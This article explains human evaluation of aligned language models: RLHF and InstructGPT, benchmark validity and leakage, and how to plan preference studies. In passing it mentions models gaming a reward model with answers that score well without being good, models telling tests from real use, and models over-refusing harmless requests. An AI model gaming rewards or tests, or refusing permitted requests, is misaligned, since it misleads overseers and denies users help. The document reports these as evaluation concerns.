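# Human evaluation of aligned language models: what tests with people show about usefulness and safety in real use

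## Aligned models, benchmarks and human evaluation

Human evaluation of language models means asking people to judge what a model writes, or observing how well people do when they use it. Today it is mostly applied to aligned language models, the kind behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as intended. Most published scores for these models come from automated tests called benchmarks, which cost far less than studies with people. Organisations rely on these scores to choose a model or decide how to use it, so it matters a great deal how well the scores predict what happens when people use the model.

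### How a pretrained model becomes an aligned one

In pretraining, a developer runs a language model over a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with state governors, gambling law and a note on what sort of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

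The classic method for that further training comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

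Next come human comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the reward model until the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one a person would prefer:

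P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the numbers are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so a language model trained against it for long enough will find answers that score highly without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved further from its starting point, the version trained on demonstrations. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

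Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, illustrated the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though continuing a random web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

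Several methods offer alternatives to RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI takes much of its feedback from a model instead of from people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Leading developers now combine many rounds of such methods, including RLHF. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This suggests that the result may be hard to score automatically.

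### Benchmarks and human evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with an automatic or pre-set way of scoring a model's outputs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the most common form as a curated selection of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun one and check the reported score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that benchmark makers start with an abstract quality, then choose concrete tasks and a metric to represent it. For example, TruthfulQA uses questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and the share of true answers represents truthfulness in general.

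*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

A human evaluation is any test whose result depends on people judging a model's outputs or using the model. People who score or compare outputs for a study are its raters. Ouyang and colleagues had models complete 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings meant to draw out abusive language. They scored the completions both with raters and with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. By both measures, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the models were also instructed to be respectful. At least on these prompts, then, the automatic scores led to the same conclusion as the human ratings, but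 rude language is a narrow quality, and helpfulness is much less precisely defined.

### Preference, help and harm

Studies with people can address quite different questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Three questions about a model require different evidence: which output people prefer, whether the model helps them do something, and whether using it harms them or others. A rater can answer the first immediately by reading two answers side by side. To answer the second, researchers have to give people a task, such as finding a bug or making a diagnosis, and compare the results of those with and without the model, because someone may like an answer that doesn't help them. Preference votes and task scores can both miss harm, which may appear weeks later or affect someone who never saw the conversation.

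These can come apart even within one short questionnaire. NIST (2025) ran a pilot in which testers chatted with applications built on generative AI. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for keeping private or dangerous information back. Afterwards testers marked how helpful and how satisfying the information was, and whether the application had revealed spoilers. NIST converted the replies to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means worse. The application scored 5.00 for both helpfulness and satisfaction, the middle of the scale, and 0.0 for spoilers, the best possible. By its testers' account it kept its secrets and was so-so company. A single overall rating would have blurred the two. (This was a small pilot, and its scores are better as an illustration than as a measurement of anything.)

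### Four levels of evidence

The source of evidence also matters. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*.

- **Model level:** properties that training gives the model itself. An example is the fact that a developer used RLHF, and what it rewarded.
- **Response level:** properties of the outputs a model produces for fixed inputs. A TruthfulQA score belongs here, and so does a vote between two single answers.
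- **Interaction level:** how the model takes part in a conversation of several turns. A benchmark called CURATe, for instance, tests whether an assistant retains safety-critical facts about a user and applies them later on.
- **Deployment level:** how a whole system containing the model behaves within an organisation's workflow, policies and oversight. An example would be a decision-support tool in a clinic, studied with the staff who use it.

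They argue for keeping these apart by expressing deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights (the internal numbers set in training), S is everything the developer wraps around the model (instructions, memory, search, tools, the screen the user sees), and C is the context (who the users are, what they want done and who is supervising). A test of M alone cannot establish what B will be unless S and C are constant or make no difference.

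They illustrate this with two imagined clinical tools that use the same model. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and shows the first reply. Another requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first tool answers the question as typed, while the second waits until it has the missing facts. Because both tools use the same weights, no test of the weights alone could distinguish them.

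The conclusion is about what a score can guarantee, and its logic seems hard to fault, but it leaves open how much S and C matter in practice. If most of the variation between deployed systems came from the model, a response-level score could still be a good predictor, and only evidence from the higher levels can show whether that is so. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that response-level tests are useful and often necessary, since they are repeatable and let outsiders compare different laboratories' models. They object, based partly on an audit of 16 benchmarks, that the field collects most of its evidence at the response level and then makes claims about deployment.

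NIST's pilot tested each application with a pre-defined set of prompts, with testers trying to break its rules (red teaming), and with testers using it for an ordinary purpose in a realistic setting (field testing). A meal-planning application scored 6.30 out of 10 for risk on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in field testing, while a travel planner's score rose from 0.72 to 2.36. The sizes of these gaps mean little, because there were only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner and five for the travel planner, and some of the meal prompts were deliberately awkward, such as a request for hot dogs for a coeliac patient. But because the fixed prompts overstated risk in one case and understated it in the other, relative to field testing, such scores can't be corrected by simply raising or lowering them all.

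### The InstructGPT evaluation

In an early and influential test of InstructGPT, OpenAI ran both human evaluations and benchmarks on the same models and found that the results conflicted.

The raters were the same team of about 40 contractors who had supplied the training data. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test favoured people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and who could handle a delicate prompt well. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

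The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, excluding those whose prompts had been used in training. For each prompt, a rater scored several models' outputs from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it followed the instruction or made up facts. The rater then ranked the outputs, with ties allowed. For most tasks, the written guidelines put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, the reverse of the priority during training. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to calculate each model's win rate, which is how often its output beat that of a fixed reference model.

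Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with a carefully chosen prefix showing how to follow instructions. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, had similar preferences. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the particular tastes of the 40 people who trained it.

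After plain RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a test of translation from French. Someone who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the training had damaged the model. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the final stage of training, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on both reading tests and on translation.

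Ouyang and colleagues also trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large compilations of public language datasets rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the kinds of tasks in the datasets. Makers of public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. About 57% of the prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no answer key. The researchers also said that it is hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type.

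The human evaluation also had gaps. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single rater because of cost. More seriously, the raters were not the customers. They had to guess from the prompt alone what its writer wanted, and nobody used the outputs for anything. The team at first also asked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. Raters instead looked for features visible in the text, such as sexual or violent content. In the terms above, the study measured preference at the response level, provided little evidence about help, and assessed harm only through proxies.

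By January 2022, the InstructGPT models had become the default in OpenAI's service for developers, according to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). They have long been superseded, as have most of the benchmarks on which their scores fell. It is still an open question whether the tasks that are easy to score resemble the ones people bring to newer models.

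## What benchmark scores measure and why they may not carry over to use

AI researchers borrowed the concept of validity from psychological testing. It covers several relations between a test and the world, including whether tasks that are easy to score resemble the ones people bring to a model. A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Construct, external and predictive validity

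Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. BBQ, a common test of social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. To find out which failing the scores reflect, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was more similar to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. The analysis didn't adjust for general ability, which may raise scores on many tests at once. Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

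External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those tested. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so even if the exam measures mathematical reasoning well, a model's score is weak evidence about problems with large, untidy numbers.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome. For example, a hospital might treat a high score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, as a forecast of good clinical work. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which MedQA scores correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance. Trials in which people use a model for medical advice test predictive validity more directly.

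### How scores and use come apart

One reason benchmark scores may not carry over to use is that the tasks are unrepresentative. *Measuring what Matters* selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models from 46,114 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Another 28.5% used only artificial tasks, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what the characters believe. Benchmark makers often used readily available data, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reused at least some data from earlier ones.

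An artificial task can be a useful test if we know how it relates to real use, as opticians know how reading an eye chart relates to ordinary sight. But only 53.4% of the benchmark papers reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers papers only up to 2024, so it misses many of the newer tests of AI agents.

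Most benchmarks also leave out the user. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 well-known benchmarks to see which aspects of the exchange between a person and a model they score. Two trained coders from outside the research team read each benchmark's documentation and gave it 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions: handling unclear requests, letting users steer the process, helping users check the output, remembering earlier turns, building shared understanding, sharing the work of fixing misunderstandings, adapting to the individual, and working within a realistic workflow. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

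All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for helping users check the output. Only τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents that must follow set policies, scored above 0 for steering, with a 1. Four benchmarks dealt seriously with interaction, but each covered a different part of it. WildBench's scores leave out most of the interaction because they rate single responses against checklists, even though the benchmark draws on more than a million logs of real user conversations.

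The eight dimensions come from research on human-computer interaction, including some of the team's own, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different research tradition would have produced a different audit. The audit covers what benchmarks measure, not how models behave, so a model could be excellent at helping users check its work without any benchmark score showing it.

To see whether the missing properties vary in practice, the same team ran three models under four sets of instructions and had coders score 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had been given. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on that dimension from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. This is some evidence that the material around a model can have a large effect or none, depending on the model. The coders judged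 only the text, so it is unknown whether real users would have caught more errors.

A simpler problem is that the questions and answers of a public benchmark can end up in the web text that developers use to train models. A model may then score well by recalling the answers, and its score is a poor guide to how it would do on new questions of the same kind. Leaks are more likely when a benchmark reuses old datasets, because the items have had longer to spread.

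Even without a leak, developers can tailor models to the test. If a company tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, some of that version's advantage will be real, and some will come from suiting the benchmark's particular questions and format. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The penalty OpenAI used in training InstructGPT guarded against the same problem, but nothing similar restrains companies competing on a leaderboard. Such competition also has benefits. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

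Finally, the scoring may miss what matters. In the review of 445 benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer counts only if it is identical to the stored one, while 13.0% used any human ratings. Exact matching suits arithmetic but can't judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Programming benchmarks usually measure the share of problems on which the model's code passes automatic tests, which may not cover everything a project's maintainers would check before accepting the code. An early study of the coding assistant Copilot, cited in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), found security flaws in nearly 40% of its solutions.

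A benchmark's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues studied why pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models alike. The formats they distinguished were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a label, and free answers that an AI judge scores. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept such as reasoning or refusal, with standardised effects of 0.28 and 0.14. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and warns against relying on multiple choice alone.

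Safety scores were especially inconsistent. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others under the same label. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several things that don't always occur together. But a buyer who reads one bias score learns little about how the model would score on another bias test. The researchers also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model turns down harmless ones. A company that published only its refusal score would be hiding, perhaps unknowingly, how often its model turns down harmless requests from ordinary users.

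### Judging teaching and predicting learning

The causes above concern differences between a test and a task. Even a task done well in experts' judgment may also fail to achieve its purpose. In American primary schools, Hardy and Kim (2026) measured both expert-judged performance and achievement of the task's purpose in *Knowledge without Wisdom*.

Researchers gave 16 language models transcript segments from mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds and had each model rate seven aspects of the teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with pupils' mistakes. The lessons came from an earlier research project covering about 350 teachers in four school districts. That project had both trained experts' ratings of the lesson videos and a calculation of each teacher's "value added", which are rarely available together. Value added means how much the pupils learned over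 a year compared with what their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

Hardy and Kim compared orderings instead of raw ratings, because one rater's 3 may be another's 4. For every pair of lessons, they checked whether the model and the outcome put the same lesson ahead. Leaving ties aside, the resulting measure, Kendall's tau, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

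Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a model ranks three lessons A, B, C from best to worst, but ranking them by how much pupils learned gives A, C, B. The two rankings agree on the order of A and B and of A and C, but disagree on B and C, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

The models' ratings matched one another much more closely than they matched the experts'. The models closest to the experts were no closer to the learning results, and in many cases their ratings had a more negative relation to learning, so they tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose pupils learned less. Hardy and Kim also combined models, giving more weight to those that scored better on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. This often made the results worse, although it should have improved them if the benchmarks captured an understanding of what helps children learn. Keeping only the ratings on which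 several models agreed often made the results worse too. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only about 15% of the variation in error, so changing them wouldn't have fixed the results.

The study has serious limits. Value added is a noisy estimate of a teacher's effect over a whole year, while the models saw only part of one lesson. They also saw it as text, without the pictures and voices the experts had. Any rater would therefore show some of this weak agreement with learning, and the negative relations should be interpreted with caution. Nobody used the models to teach, so the results don't show that an AI tutor would harm pupils. They do undermine the use of models as stand-in judges of teaching. Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their ratings are right if the models share the same mistaken idea of a good lesson.

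### The "evaluation gap"

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which generative AI did well on tests but was disappointing in use. They conclude that developers should evaluate it by its effect on people's abilities, not by the quality of its outputs. They group the failures into three types. "Proxy displacement" means treating a convenient score as if it were the thing of interest. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking today's performance with the AI's help for lasting ability. "Distributional concealment" means letting a good average hide bad results for some groups.

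Their alternative is to measure utility, which they define as a change in a person's capability:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measurements, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember, for a particular person, goal and setting. The definition doesn't specify what "before" refers to, and the choice changes the result. For example, a student might score 65 on a test in September, then 80 with an AI assistant and 60 without it in December. A school would want to know both that the assistant adds 20 points to the student's unaided score in December and that the student's own ability has fallen by 5 points since September.

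The position is persuasive about what to measure, but the 28 cases are weaker evidence about language models, partly because some involve other technology. These include a hospital prediction system that missed 67% of sepsis cases and COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. More importantly, a collection of disappointments can show that the gap occurs in many fields, but not how often. Measuring its frequency would require starting from a list of deployments and checking how each one went.

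A milder version of the claim now has official backing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before its release do "not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The word "reliably" allows that tests predict well in some circumstances. They add that tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. On risk, they point to models' growing ability to tell a test from real use. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus among governments and experts that the gap exists, but it draws on the same report and so adds little independent evidence.

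### Evidence that benchmarks predict preferences

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored four of Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' conversations with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The comparisons covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, each judged by at least three people. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as how to make minestrone or reword a message to a neighbour about parking.

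Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. When a version of Llama did better on tests of common sense or reading comprehension, people generally liked its conversations better too. But ratings for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks, and ratings for safety and for handling attempts to draw out dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Choosing models by their general scores would therefore have tended to favor less safe ones. Perhaps more capable models were easier to manipulate.

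The study's main weakness is its sample of only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models would be identical by chance one time in 24. The four models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size, and almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. The study also predicted the human ratings from about 150 benchmark scores, using an equation fitted to three models and tested on the fourth. The predictions were good, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. A fairer test would include models of similar size from different companies, since buyers usually choose among those. The ratings also measure which conversation people preferred, not whether the advice worked when they followed it.

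Gutierrez and colleagues had far more models and started from the idea that some of a benchmark's questions may match what people prefer even if its total score doesn't. They used existing results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks and gave each question a weight instead of counting them all equally. Suppose model A gets 90% on trivia and 50% on following instructions, while model B gets 60% and 70%. With equal weights, A scores 70 and B scores 65. If users prefer B, a weight of 0.3 on trivia and 0.7 on instructions puts B ahead by 67 to 62. The researchers used an algorithm to find such weights for thousands of questions, with the same equation that turns a reward model's scores into a predicted preference. They then tested the weights on models that hadn't been used to set them.

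Among models with 70 billion parameters or more, unweighted benchmark scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with helpfulness (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Reweighting raised it to 0.71. This suggests that benchmarks contain more useful information than their total scores show.

However, the "preferences" in this experiment came from reward models, not people. With a different reward model as the target, the correlation after reweighting reached only 0.33. The method also works only where a benchmark already has some positive relation to the preference in question, and it needed roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to perform best. As few as 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but the team found no way to identify them in advance. The method is a promising way to improve a ranking, but it has not yet been tested against human votes.

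The low starting correlation of 0.15 also fits poorly with the more optimistic reading of Schaeffer and colleagues. This may be because benchmarks easily separate a small model from a large one but don't separate large models well from each other. That is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways, including their source of preferences.

### Ranking models and predicting success

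Benchmarks can rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong impression of how useful the models are. Suppose five models have the following results, where the last column is the share of attempts in which users complete a real task with the model's help.

| Model | Benchmark score | Users' success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 33% |
| C | 80% | 36% |
| D | 90% | 39% |
| E | 95% | 40.5% |

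The correlation is a perfect 1, because all five points lie on a straight line:

users' success = 12 + 0.3 × benchmark score

The benchmark is a reliable guide for choosing among the five models, and E is the best choice. But every model's score is at least double its users' success rate, and E's is 2.3 times as high. Ten more points on the benchmark bring only three more points of user success. All five models score well above 50%, but none would suit an organisation that needs half of its users to succeed.

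The benchmark also doesn't show whether people do better with a model than without one. If the same people succeed 38% of the time with a search engine instead, models D and E help them slightly, while A, B and C leave them worse off.

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line and whether that line rises or falls, but not its height or steepness. Once researchers know the 12 and the 0.3, they can turn a benchmark score into a sensible forecast, but they can only learn those numbers by watching people use at least two of the models. They would also have to recheck the numbers for different users or a redesigned product. For some qualities even the line's direction may change, as it did for the safety ratings of Llama 2 Chat.

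## How to design a human evaluation of an alignment method

Suppose a company runs an assistant for everyday advice, such as how to word a complaint or whether two painkillers are safe together. It trained the current model, D, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and has also trained a second model, R, from the same base with RLHF. RLHF costs more because it needs a separate reward model, so the company will switch only if people find R clearly more helpful and R does no more harm than D. Its researchers plan a human evaluation to test both conditions.

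### The claim and the comparison

"R is better than D" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify for whom, at what, or by how much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for reporting a result. It names the people and task, the treatment, what the treatment was compared with, the outcome, the period, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. Filling in most of the template before the study is a good way to find out what nobody has decided yet. The company might end up with two claims:

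- Adults in Britain who ask for everyday advice prefer R's answers to D's at least 55% of the time.
- On risky requests, R's share of harmful answers is no more than two percentage points higher than D's.

Statistics can't supply the 55%. It is a judgment about how large an improvement would justify the cost.

The two models should differ only in the alignment method. They need the same base model and the same human comparisons as training data. They also need a similar amount of tuning, or the method that was tuned more will probably win. Training also involves chance, so if each method is run only once, a difference between the two models may not come from the methods. To draw a conclusion about RLHF and DPO in general, the researchers would have to train several models with each.

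They should also run both models with the same instructions, settings and interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collected 19,000 replies from four commercial models to the same set of posts, some through the ordinary chat interface and some through the developer interface. The amount of sycophancy differed between the two interfaces. A team that tested R through one and D through the other could mistake that difference for an effect of training.

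### Prompts and participants

The best source of prompts is a random sample of what the assistant's users ask, with their permission and without personal details. If researchers write the prompts themselves, they tend to test what they already have in mind. Both models should answer every prompt, so that an unusually hard one affects both. It is better to have many prompts judged once each than to have many raters judge the same hundred, because a result from a hundred prompts may not hold for others.

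If the team reuses prompts, its analysis should treat them as a sample from a larger population. Mandujano Reyes (2026) does this in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* by splitting each score into an effect of the model, an effect of the question and noise. The method also covers comparisons of more than two models, where false alarms become more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%.

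Few everyday requests are risky. If 2% are, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 risky requests, which is too few to compare models on harm. Researchers therefore need a separate set of risky prompts and should report its results separately.

A narrower set of prompts may make a difference easier to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter any prompt and choose between two models' answers, with votes on MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences clearer, but the evidence is mixed, because across all the pairs studied the typical winning margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench. A company that wants to know how models perform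 on its own users' requests would do better to sample those requests and collect more comparisons.

The participants should resemble the users. In the InstructGPT evaluation, contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. The company can avoid much of this guessing by recruiting adults who use such assistants and asking them to judge answers to requests they might make themselves, or ideally ones they wrote. But for risky prompts, the company needs people with relevant knowledge, such as pharmacists for questions about medicines, because a layperson may not notice that a dose is dangerous.

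### What the raters see and do

Comparing single answers is quick, and both models get the same request. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so raters soon end up comparing replies to different messages. But some qualities appear only over several turns, such as whether a model abandons correct advice when the user objects. The company could use single answers for the main comparison and randomly assign a smaller group of participants to hold whole conversations with R or D.

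The instructions should ask about help and harm separately, for example "Which answer would help you more?" and "Could following this answer injure someone?" For helpfulness, a choice between "A", "B" and "no difference" is probably better than a score out of 100. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 human evaluations that other laboratories had repeated. Most of those with the closest repeat results gave raters three options or fewer, and relative judgments were somewhat more consistent across repeats than scores for single outputs. The collection is small and varied, so the format may not be the cause of these patterns.

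Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Even with the names removed, they may recognize a model by a habit, such as ending every reply with an offer of further help. The order of the answers must also be random. Suppose raters choose the answer on the left 55% of the time, whatever it contains. If R always appeared on the left, it would win 55% of comparisons against an identical copy of itself, which is exactly the difference the company is looking for.

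Length is harder to deal with, because people may prefer longer answers for their thoroughness or merely because they look thorough. Suppose R wins 60% of comparisons when its answer is longer and 46% when its answer is shorter, and it writes the longer answer 80% of the time. Its overall win rate is 57%. If each model wrote the longer answer equally often, R would win 53%, below the company's threshold. Both figures are valid. The 57% describes the models as users would encounter them, while the 53% is closer to the value of the content apart from its length. The researchers should report both and decide beforehand which one to compare with the threshold. They could also ask both models for answers of about 150 words, but this would change the product they are testing.

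### Outcomes and preregistration

A study of this kind measures many outcomes, such as win rates by topic, ratings of clarity, time spent reading and several kinds of harm. If a team tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one outcome will appear to show a difference. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends choosing a single main outcome before the study begins, along with the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

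Preregistration means posting the plan to a public, time-stamped registry before collecting data. The company's plan would state the two claims, the number of comparisons, the rules for handling ties and careless raters, and the exact analysis. Researchers can still explore the rest of the data, but readers can see which results came from the plan. Preregistration is useful only if the team follows the plan or reports any departures.

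### How many comparisons

If R's true win rate is 55%, a small study may miss the difference by bad luck. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. The company also wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when the models are equally good. The number of independent comparisons it needs is

n = (1.960 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783

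The 1.960 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much a single comparison varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Detecting a win rate of 52.5% would take about 3,140 comparisons.

The total of 783 includes only comparisons where the rater picks a winner. If raters answer "no difference" a fifth of the time and the analysis drops those answers, the team has to collect 979 comparisons.

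The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't true when one person makes several. Someone who likes brief answers will favour the briefer model again and again, so that person's tenth comparison adds less information than the first. The within-rater correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. If each rater makes m comparisons, the team must multiply its sample by the design effect:

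design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the company needs about 1,135 comparisons with a winner.

| Comparisons per rater | Design effect | Comparisons needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 783 | 783 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,135 | 114 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 2,701 | 55 |

Recruiting more raters soon becomes more useful than collecting more comparisons from the same ones. With a correlation of 0.05 between comparisons by the same rater, 40 raters would each have to make about 875 comparisons to match 783 independent ones. Ten raters could never provide more information than 200 independent comparisons, however many they made.

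Lee found that correlated judgments made almost no difference in the Chatbot Arena data. But that analysis covered correlation among votes on the same prompt, and Arena visitors rarely enter the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that correlation is harmless when paid raters judge dozens of pairs. In planning the sycophancy study, the researchers calculated that they needed 796 observations per condition to tell 50% from 57%. They acknowledged that this assumed independent observations, although their analysis involved repeated ones. It is better to simulate the study. The team invents raters with plausible habits, generates thousands of artificial datasets and counts how often the planned analysis finds the difference. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a ranking of 24 systems that turn recordings into written music. With 30 comparisons each,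 80 participants were enough to reach the target of recovering the ranking at least 90% of the time. The researchers recruited 106.

Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and using it to calculate the sample size for the full study. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies a study of about 731 comparisons at 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot doesn't establish which model is better. A pilot is good for finding confusing instructions and broken web pages, but the sample size should be based on the smallest difference worth acting on.

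To detect an increase in harmful answers from perhaps 2% to 4%, the company needs each model to answer about 1,140 risky prompts, and more if the judgments aren't independent. If a test finds no harmful answers in 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 harmful answers a year for a service with a million risky requests.

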